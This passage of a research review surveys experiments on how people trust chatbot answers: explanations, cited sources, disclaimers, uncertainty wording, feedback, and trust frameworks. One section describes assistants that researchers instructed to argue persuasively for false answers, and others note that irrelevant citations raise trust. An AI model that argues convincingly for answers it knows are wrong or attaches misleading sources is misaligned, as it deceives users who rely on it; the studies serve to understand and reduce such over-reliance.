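ChatGPT gave sources in 17 cases in the first round and 30 in the second, mostly because people had started asking for them. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until they checked the sources. Prompting skill got this participant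 the sources, but they still needed evaluation skill to see that the sources contradicted the answer.

Contradictions also made people suspicious. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later gave the year as 2006. The participant questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then tested these features in an experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the web themselves.

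| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

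When people saw only an answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, so d′ was negative. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the acceptance rates.

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers (11 points versus 5), but the difference was not significant. Explanations also made people much less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error.

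An explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right. To produce the wrong responses, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph each time. Such a paragraph is an argument for the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it. Yet nine of the 16 people in the earlier study thought ChatGPT's responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

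Sources did better. When an answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .002), so sources seem to have improved people's judgement. People spent about 11 seconds longer per question with sources when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. They also felt more confident with sources, even when Theta was wrong.

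Chatbots that cite sources usually explain their answers too. Adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Removing the explanation would have cut acceptance of wrong answers further, but people would also have rejected more right ones. Which is better depends on p, the share of the chatbot's answers that are right:

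correct final answers with sources only = 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p)

correct final answers with both = 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, people would answer 69% of the questions correctly with sources only and 74% with sources and explanations. Explanations can therefore be worth having even though they increase over-reliance, if the chatbot is usually right and its errors aren't especially harmful.

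### Do people open the sources?

Most of Theta's users (189 of 308) opened no source links, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still accepted its answer 63% of the time, but they gave the right answer more often than those who had sources and didn't open any (37% compared with 24%). People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

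Some people reacted to the presence of sources rather than their content. In comments after the experiment, 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. This shortcut would have worked reasonably well with Theta, whose links were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, but it fails if a chatbot attaches links that don't support its answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Random citations don't support the answer, so the extra trust was unjustified.

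People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Finding an irrelevant source might lower trust, but people who already distrust an answer also have more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues start from the idea that trust means not monitoring someone, which fits the second explanation just as well. They measured reported trust, not whether people accepted right and wrong answers, so their results can't be compared directly with those for Theta. The two experiments are still compatible, because a source can help people who read it and mislead people who only notice that it's there.

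To the tenant in Glasgow, a link to an English government page would look as official as a link to a Scottish one. The link would help only if they opened it and noticed which country the page covers.

Designers can make sources easier to inspect. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (January 2026) tested four layouts on 372 US adults, who wrote short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot that searched the web. The sources appeared in a list that users had to expand, a small card that opened when users pointed at a citation, a list below each answer, or a sidebar next to the relevant text.

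The layout changed how people looked at sources, but none of the layouts significantly changed trust. People moved the mouse over an average of 33 source cards with the sidebar, compared with 5 when they had to expand a list. Some of the movements over the sidebar were probably accidental, because its cards were always on the screen. People spent the most time reading sources with the expandable list (69 seconds in total) and the least with the pop-up cards (23 seconds). With every layout, they opened fewer than one source per message on average.

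The sidebar seemed to help people use evidence when the chatbot cited a lot of it. He and Liu had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. Compared with the expandable list, the estimated effect of the sidebar on the overall score was:

−0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

The sidebar therefore did worse with few citations and better with more than about 18. The average conversation had 26 citations. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of citations, and participants had to cite at least four sources, which gave them an unusual reason to look at the citations. The scores measured how well people combined and weighed evidence, not whether they noticed false claims.

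### Contradictions and expressions of doubt

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence that the answer was wrong. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half.

People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Nineteen participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for disagreeing with Theta. The difference may partly reflect the questions, since only three had contradictions and the researchers didn't add them deliberately. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

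People still accepted most of the contradictory answers, which is striking because the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge. A contradiction in a long legal letter would be harder to spot, so Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

Chatbots can also express doubt in words, and the wording affects how often people rely on their answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Such wording can help only if the chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

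Kim and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty in AI-assisted search in 2024, before their work on Theta. Their later review of this and similar experiments concludes that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on answers appropriately. People in the 2024 experiment rarely opened the source links, which was one reason to study sources separately.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and hidden answers

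A reminder to check takes little effort to add, but people may find it too easy to ignore. Researchers have therefore also tried "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can accept advice, for example by delaying the recommendation or leaving it out. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that these features can reduce over-reliance on AI. Because they make advice harder to use, they might also lead people to ignore good advice.

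Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 US adults, later excluding three. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers gave them roughly equal amounts of good and bad advice.

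One group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it because the chatbot might not know their full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group got advice with the direct answer removed. On the logic questions, the advice argued for an option without naming it, and on the estimates it left out the final calculation.

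For the estimates, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. In the table, people followed the advice if they moved more than 1% of the way toward it. Advice is classed as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess, and bad otherwise.

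| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: bad advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: good advice ignored | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Logic: d′, calculated from these rates | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Estimates: bad advice followed | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Estimates: good advice ignored | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting words and hiding the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to ignore more good advice, although those increases could be due to chance. On the estimates, hiding the answer clearly made people ignore both good and bad advice more often. The d′ calculated from these rates, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, was 0.30 with ordinary advice and 0.26 with hidden answers, so people became less willing to follow advice but no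 better at judging it. Some probably didn't bother to finish the calculation.

The disclaimer had the most promising result. On the logic questions, it alone significantly improved the researchers' overall measure, the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice (p = .04). But the researchers compared this ratio 12 times, across three features, two tasks and three definitions of following an estimate, so one such result would be unsurprising even if none of the features worked. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the estimates, and none of the features significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

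Highlighting has a more basic problem, which is that a low-probability word isn't necessarily part of a doubtful claim. A model might give "landlord" and "owner" similar probabilities, although the choice doesn't matter to the tenant, but assign a high probability to the wrong deadline. Participants knew that the highlighting meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and said it made them less confident. On the estimates, they were also less likely to adopt good advice completely (30% versus 47%).

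Across all groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. The disclaimer group did somewhat better, because when they followed advice, their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong (p = .04).

The disclaimer added almost no time. Highlighting slowed people down, and hiding the answer slowed them most. On the estimates, relative to their time on the original question, people with hidden answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with ordinary advice. Spending more time did not reliably lead to better decisions.

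All participants, including those given ordinary advice, had to answer on their own before seeing the advice. That may have made everyone think harder than they would with a chatbot at home, where people can read its answer before forming their own. The features might have larger effects outside the experiment, or people in a hurry might ignore them.

### Warnings in more ordinary settings

People may not notice a general warning. In an experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice to someone considering buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. Half of them also read a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum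 the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received this information, but excluding them changed the results little. The advice was also accurate, so a large fall in trust would have been a mistake. This disclaimer did little to change people's opinions, but the experiment didn't test whether it would protect them from a wrong answer.

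*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a classroom experiment in which 199 computer science students at a Canadian university answered a difficult question about databases, consulted a tutor based on GPT-4 and revised their answers. The tutor made real errors and often gave poor help. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point out of 7.

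For half of the students, the tutor ended its responses with a reminder to check them. These students' scores fell by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .06). The reminders may have made students less willing to follow bad advice, but the researchers didn't test whether the reminders also made students ignore good advice. The researchers added the reminder through the tutor's instructions, and this change might also have affected other parts of its answers.

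Students who saw the reminders wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = .03). The reminders often mentioned that the tutor might not know the student's context, so students may have given more of it. A specific warning could therefore improve prompts as well as encourage checking. The researchers didn't establish whether the longer messages contained more useful information.

Some students also saw the tutor's full instructions or a summary of its goals before they used it. Neither affected their scores. Those who saw the full instructions became less overconfident than students who saw neither, and more often rephrased the assignment question instead of pasting it in. But both kinds of information raised students' expectations of the tutor, and their ratings of its helpfulness later fell more than other students' ratings.

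Interface features can also change what people intend to do. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's advice on travel and sleep. Half saw an added reminder to check the advice and labels, such as "authoritative source A", that didn't identify a real source. The study didn't test participants' judgement.

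People who saw the additions intended more strongly to check the advice (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for people who didn't see them) and found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy (5.20, compared with 5.39). The two groups didn't measurably differ in how much they intended to rely on the advice. Of those who saw the additions, 42% opened a short panel of source information when offered it, compared with 27% of those who didn't, but this difference could be chance (p = .07). The additions didn't make the advice measurably harder to read or understand.

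Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", but they calculated it by subtracting people's intention to check the advice from their intention to rely on it, regardless of whether the advice was right. Someone who planned to check everything and rely on nothing would get the best possible score, even if the chatbot were always right. All the advice in the study was deliberately cautious and contained no errors, so the results can't show whether the additions reduced over-reliance.

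### Feedback on how people use a chatbot

Another approach is to show people how much of their work they are handing over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 UK adults who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. During practice, most could ask an assistant for hints, a partial result or the complete answer. After each practice problem, some received metacognitive feedback, a short summary of what they had asked for and what this meant for their own practice. The feedback ended with something to notice about their understanding, but didn't tell them to use the assistant less.

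People who received no feedback or other intervention asked for the complete answer to 18% of the practice problems and later got 62% of the test questions right. Those who received only feedback asked for the complete answer to 13% of the problems and got 67% of the test questions right. The researchers' planned tests didn't compare these two groups alone, but included two more groups, one with feedback and one without, who earned fewer points for correct answers when they asked for more help. Across all four groups, people with feedback asked for fewer complete answers (p = .026) and did better on the test (p = .030), but both results were only narrowly significant, in one-sided tests. The points scheme didn't significantly change either outcome. People who practised without an assistant scored 65% on the test, so feedback may have prevented a loss from using AI rather than produced a gain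 over working alone.

The feedback mainly reduced repeat requests for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one with and without feedback. But after asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without.

Feedback didn't measurably improve how well people judged their own performance. Before the test, people with feedback alone underestimated their scores by an average of 0.60 questions out of six, compared with 0.53 for people with the assistant alone. Maier and colleagues also used a measure called AUC to assess how well people's confidence distinguished their right test answers from their wrong ones. It was 0.75 with feedback and 0.70 without. Neither the underestimates nor the AUC differed significantly across the groups. The AUC was imprecise because the researchers had to exclude everyone who got all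 six questions right or all six wrong.

These measures concern people's own answers, not the chatbot's. The experiment shows that people can learn to ask for different kinds of help without becoming measurably better at judging what they know. It can't show whether feedback would make people more likely to notice a wrong answer from the chatbot, because the assistant was designed to give correct help.

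### How the features compare

In this table, "points" are percentage points, and the comparison is with the same kind of answer without the feature.

| Feature | Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Up 5 points | Down 11 points | Fewer follow-up questions | Moderate, and consistent with earlier research |
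| Accurate sources | Down 10 points without an explanation, 6 with one | Down 6 and 2 points, possibly by chance | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Moderate, from one large experiment |
| Random citations | Not measured, but trust rises | Not measured | Unjustified trust if people don't check | Weak for reliance |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Down 14 points | Not tested | Careful reading | Weak, from three questions |
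| Expressions of doubt | Falls with some wordings | Can rise if right answers also sound doubtful | Little reading time | Mixed |
| Disclaimer | Down 12 points on logic, unclear on estimates | No clear change | Almost none | Weak and inconsistent |
| Highlighted words | Down 18 points on logic, unclear on estimates | Possibly up on logic | More time, lower ratings | Weak |
| Hidden answer | Down 19 points on logic, 28 on estimates | Possibly up on logic, up 24 points on estimates | Up to about twice the relative time | Moderate evidence of greater wariness |
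| Source layout | Not measured | Not measured | Depends on the layout | None for reliance |
| Tutor's instructions shown | No clear change | Not tested | Short reading task | Weak, from one class |
| Source labels and a reminder | Not measured, but people intend to check more | Not measured | No measurable extra effort | Weak for reliance |
| Feedback on AI use | Not measured | Not measured | A short summary after each task | None for reliance, moderate for learning |

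## Does experience with a chatbot correct misplaced trust?

Most people use the same chatbot many times, so they might learn how far to trust it without training or special features. Bouyzourn and Birch summarise the usual view, in which users keep updating their estimate of a system's reliability and trust "grows slowly but erodes quickly". On that view, misplaced trust should correct itself after a few bad answers, but only if users find out which answers were bad.

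### Looking for problems

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants held 551 conversations with it and could flag any problem they noticed. They mostly tested topics from their everyday lives and often failed to find the problems they had expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

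According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as their own audit of the chatbot. They often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could easily miss subtler ones, such as implicit social bias.

The rise in trust may be justified. Someone who expected a string of offensive answers and found only one has a reason to trust the chatbot more, and people who started out too suspicious may have ended up with a more accurate view of it. But Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants relied heavily on how well the chatbot seemed to perform and how useful it was, and that they took its answers to be deliberate and reasoned. If so, an hour of ordinary use might have raised their trust just as much as looking for faults did.

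People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems, so they were less likely to find a reason to lower their trust.

### What a short test can show

A few good answers are weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. If a user asks n questions, the chatbot gets a share e of such questions wrong, and the user notices a share v of the errors, then:

chance of noticing no errors = (1 − e × v)ⁿ

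Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot five questions and would notice any error. The tenant has a 33% chance of noticing no errors if the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and a 90% chance if it is wrong 2% of the time. Noticing no errors is therefore some evidence that the chatbot is the more accurate one. If the tenant notices only half the errors, the chances rise to 59% and 95%, so noticing none is much weaker evidence.

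Rare errors take far more questions to find than common ones. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a user who spots every error must ask 59 questions to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one, and a user who spots half of the errors must ask 119.

These figures apply only if the test questions resemble the ones the user will later rely on the chatbot to answer. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still get a tenancy deadline wrong, and ten correct answers about English law are weak evidence that it will be right about Scottish law.

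Users' prompting skill limits what they can learn by testing a chatbot, because many faults appear only when someone compares its answers to slightly different prompts. To find out whether a chatbot assumes English law, a tenant could ask the same question three times, once for Leeds, once for Glasgow and once with no city. A tenant who doesn't know that the country matters would have no reason to try this. Bias can also go unnoticed without a comparison. A reference for a job applicant may look fair until the user changes the applicant's name and gets a less enthusiastic one.

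The necessary skill may not be very technical. Penn State reports that in a contest to get biased answers from chatbots, everyday users' intuitive strategies worked as well as experts' technical ones. But the contestants were looking for bias and had to explain what was wrong with each answer they submitted. Most users have to think of a possible fault, think of a prompt that would reveal it, and then recognise the fault when it appears.

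### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from a much clearer record of failure. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. It was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

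Participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while those in the second received no feedback. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and some of them saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often people who had conversations adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
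|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback (experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback (experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right, with feedback (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right, no feedback (experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

Four wrong answers in a row sharply reduced people's reliance on the assistant when they received feedback, but did not measurably reduce it otherwise. Even with feedback, the unsure participants followed the assistant 61% of the time, whereas their low confidence alone would have led them to switch about 40% of the time. They later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

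Feedback showing that the assistant had been reliable also made its next mistake more persuasive. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. After four right answers, the wrong one led 67% of people with feedback to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% of people without feedback.

People therefore seem to have learned from feedback about the assistant in general, but not about whether a particular answer was right. In the first experiment, the fifth answer was right for about half the participants. Participants adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be chance. In signal detection terms, feedback changed people's willingness to accept advice, but there was no sign that it improved their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

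### Noticing errors without losing trust

People who received no feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted the wrong answers were no warier of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

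How well people resisted wrong advice also depended on their confidence in their own answer. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated that people who were 50% confident adopted right and wrong advice almost equally often, while people who were 90% confident adopted right advice about 17 percentage points more often than wrong advice. But people usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Even when participants were at least 90% confident in their first answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

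### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". They measured reliance, or how often people adopted answers, rather than trust itself, but the pattern still conflicts with the idea that trust grows slowly.

The best evidence comes from the fourth experiment, in which US adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant and always received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. After GPT-5 had given four right answers, they adopted its answer 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. After it had given two right and two wrong answers, they adopted its answer 55% of the time.

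"Lost rather than gained" is slightly too strong, because people can also gain trust in a chatbot. Reliance started at 83%, so it had more room to fall than to rise. The first answers were also right more often than the later ones, which made them easier to accept. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers added after planning the study, reliance on GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90% after four right answers (p = .041).

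Several features of the experiments may have made learning harder than it would be elsewhere. The assistants had instructions to argue as persuasively as they could, even for false answers, and participants earned nothing for being right. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted just over a minute on average, and all five took place in one session.

In another respect, misplaced trust is harder to correct in real life. These participants saw as many as four errors in four questions. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of making no errors in five answers, so its users would often have no errors to learn from, even if someone told them whether each answer was right.

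### Trust while writing an essay

People who write with a chatbot rarely get feedback on its accuracy. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own (self-efficacy).

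On average, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn and self-efficacy fell by 0.12. The average conversation had between four and five turns, so each changed by about half a point. Most people's ratings stayed within a point or so of where they started. The others followed a few patterns, which went with different kinds of prompt:

| Pattern | Share of writers | Prompts they used more |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy fell | 27.5% | Requests to edit the text, compared with writers whose self-efficacy was stable |
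| Self-efficacy fell, then recovered | 10.9% | Requests for feedback, compared with writers whose self-efficacy fell |
| Trust rose | 15.6% | Requests for information, compared with writers whose trust was stable |

Writers whose self-efficacy fell often asked the model for a draft and then for edits, or for one edit after another. Compared with writers whose self-efficacy stayed stable, they had more of the model's wording and ideas in their essays and felt less like the author.

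The main analysis by Park and colleagues compared each person's overall mix of prompts with their overall pattern of ratings, so it can't establish which changed first. They think it plausible that asking for edits undermines people's confidence and asking for feedback restores it, because a writer who asks for feedback still decides what to change. But people who already feel they are struggling may ask for edits because they can't see how to fix the text themselves. A difficult topic or a shortage of time could also lead people both to ask for edits and to feel less confident. Researchers could test whether the type of request affects confidence by randomly assigning some writers to ask only for edits and others only for feedback.

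It is also unclear whether useful information made people trust the model more, or whether people asked for information once they trusted it enough. Park and colleagues also found that trust rose mainly among people who had started with less of it. This is partly because they counted only rises of at least two points, which are impossible for anyone who starts at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

The study didn't compare people's trust with the accuracy of what GPT-4.1 told them, so it's unclear whether the increase was justified. Park and colleagues suggest that writers treat each fluent reply as another success. A writer who asks for a scientific study to support an argument and gets a convincing description of one may count that as a success without looking up the study.

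### Who checks the answers?

Users can get their own feedback on a chatbot's answers by looking them up. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that could search the web and gave links. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to see Google results for each question and could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

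Participants checked the chatbot's answers mostly out of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none for any question. They were not measurably more or less likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, but more likely to send further messages to the chatbot that gave the answer. People visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. People who knew more AI terms did not check answers measurably more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

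The paper treats trust as an attitude that people brought to the study. However, participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so those who had checked and found errors may have lowered their ratings. Ding and colleagues similarly found that people who checked citations trusted answers less, but left open whether checking caused the lower trust. It would be appropriate for checking to lower trust in a chatbot that is wrong half the time.

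Visiting more websites did not make people measurably more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The paper's answer is Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranks Venezuela higher. A participant who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could therefore find a source that agreed with it. Checking a train time or a legal deadline on an official site should work better.

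People who used other AI sources more, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary of search results, were more accurate overall. The paper recommends checking answers this way, but the evidence is weak. People weren't measurably more accurate on the particular questions for which they used these sources more, so heavier users may already have been better at this kind of task. A second chatbot could also repeat the first one's mistake if both learned from the same misleading pages.

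In these conflicts, the half of participants who used a version of the chatbot with emojis and friendly phrases agreed with its wrong answers more often (p = .030). The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, but not quite significant (p = .057). The friendly tone therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general.

### How people question answers in real conversations

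Biswas and Lin examined what people do when nobody has given them a task, whereas participants in experiments are told to answer questions or look for faults. Users disputed, or asked for support for, fewer than three in ten of the checkable answers they replied to.

The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in that group (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). This may be because users can see immediately when code doesn't run, whereas a false claim doesn't make a paragraph read any worse.

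If users learned from a bad answer, they might question the next one more closely. But questioning one answer seems to make users only slightly more likely to question the next, if at all. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that difference arose because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 8, depending on the method and on which conversations they included.

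These records can't show what users believed or looked up elsewhere. The analysis didn't establish which answers were right, so it can't distinguish sensible doubt from mistaken doubt. It also left out answers that users didn't reply to, so a user who saw an error and gave up on the chatbot wouldn't count as a sceptic.

The sample and labels add further uncertainty. People had chosen to share some of the conversations publicly, and the others came from users who had agreed to have their chats collected. A language model labelled the replies. One person reviewed 200 that it had labelled as requests for support and 200 that it had labelled as disputes, and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model had missed.

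### When experience corrects trust

Experience is most likely to correct misplaced trust when users can see errors, get feedback quickly and test the chatbot in varied ways. The evidence for these three conditions is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for feedback, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random and found that it determined whether people learned from the assistant's record. Participants who got feedback got it immediately, from a source they had little reason to doubt. A tenant who finds out months later that a claim failed will probably learn less, especially if the landlord might have refused to pay anyway, but none of these experiments compared early feedback with late.

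Noticing errors seems necessary to correct misplaced trust, but not sufficient. People who got no feedback resisted some wrong answers but relied on the assistant as much as before. In the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, trust rose even among people who had found a problem. Errors may affect trust more when the user can prove them, as when a program crashes or a sum doesn't add up.

No study here tested whether varied questions help. The argument for them is mainly statistical, since a test can reveal faults only in the kinds of answer it covers. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a varied set of questions with an answer key, letting others make up their own questions, and comparing how well each group predicts the chatbot's errors on new questions.

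Even under good conditions, people may learn only how often a chatbot is right, and not which of its answers to doubt. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they received feedback and a bonus, but they were solving puzzles they could work out for themselves, and the tenant can't work out a legal deadline that way. The tenant could learn something narrower from experience, for instance that this chatbot tends to apply English law unless the prompt names a Scottish city. Even that would require looking up the law at least once and comparing it with the chatbot's answer.

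## Which frameworks explain these findings?

Some frameworks for explaining why people trust AI systems focus on the interface, others on the evidence users have about a system, and others on the users themselves. One recent study argues that regular users make no decision about whether to trust these systems.

The frameworks are easier to compare using one case, in which the tenant writes the detailed prompt about the deposit and the chatbot returns a polished letter with the wrong legal deadline.

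### The cue route and the action route

Sundar proposed the MAIN model of cues and mental shortcuts. *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020), his later paper, gives a broader account of how people interact with AI. It says people respond to how an AI looks or what it appears to do (the cue route) and to what happens when they work with it (the action route).

Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* describes cues such as a human-like voice or Netflix's notes on why it recommends a film. The same cue can raise or lower trust, because the machine heuristic can lead people to expect an AI to be precise but also cold and unyielding. Sundar argues that if an interface offers no clear cues, users rely on past experience and naive theories about algorithms.

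Prompting belongs to the action route. Users decide what to ask, read the answer and ask for changes, so they may feel in control of the result even when they can't judge it. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared replying to emails without AI, by writing prompts, and by answering questions that an AI generated. Participants reported less agency and control when they answered questions than when they wrote prompts. But the reported statistics imply that the study had only 12 participants, and feeling in control isn't the same as trusting the response.

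It can be hard to predict which features will make users feel in control. In the smart-lock experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, answering questions made people more willing to accept the result than pressing a button to send a ready-made request. The questions gave people more to do in that experiment, but in the email study, answering questions gave people less to do than writing a prompt. Sundar also warns that an AI that constantly asks questions is no longer convenient, so giving users more to do isn't always better.

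### From the system's quality to the user's judgement

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, describe how a system's real qualities reach the user. Their model, MATCH, is a chain:

model's qualities → features of the system → cues → careful or quick processing → trust

Users can't directly observe what a model can do, what its developers intended it for, or how it reaches its results. They see cues to these qualities in the generated content, in information about the model and in the ways they can interact with it. As in the elaboration likelihood model, people without the motivation or ability to examine the cues carefully tend to rely on shortcuts. For example, a housing lawyer can check the deadline in a generated letter, while a tenant may go by the letter's tone.

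MATCH therefore clearly accounts for evaluation skill but not for prompting skill. It treats the ability to customise a system mainly as another cue, which may suggest that the system can improve or that its developers want to serve users. It doesn't describe how a user's request affects the answer's quality.

Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if developers use it honestly, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads users to well-calibrated trust. Researchers can test calibration by changing that quality and measuring whether trust changes with it. The letter's polish isn't a warranted cue, because the letter would look equally polished whether its deadline was right or wrong.

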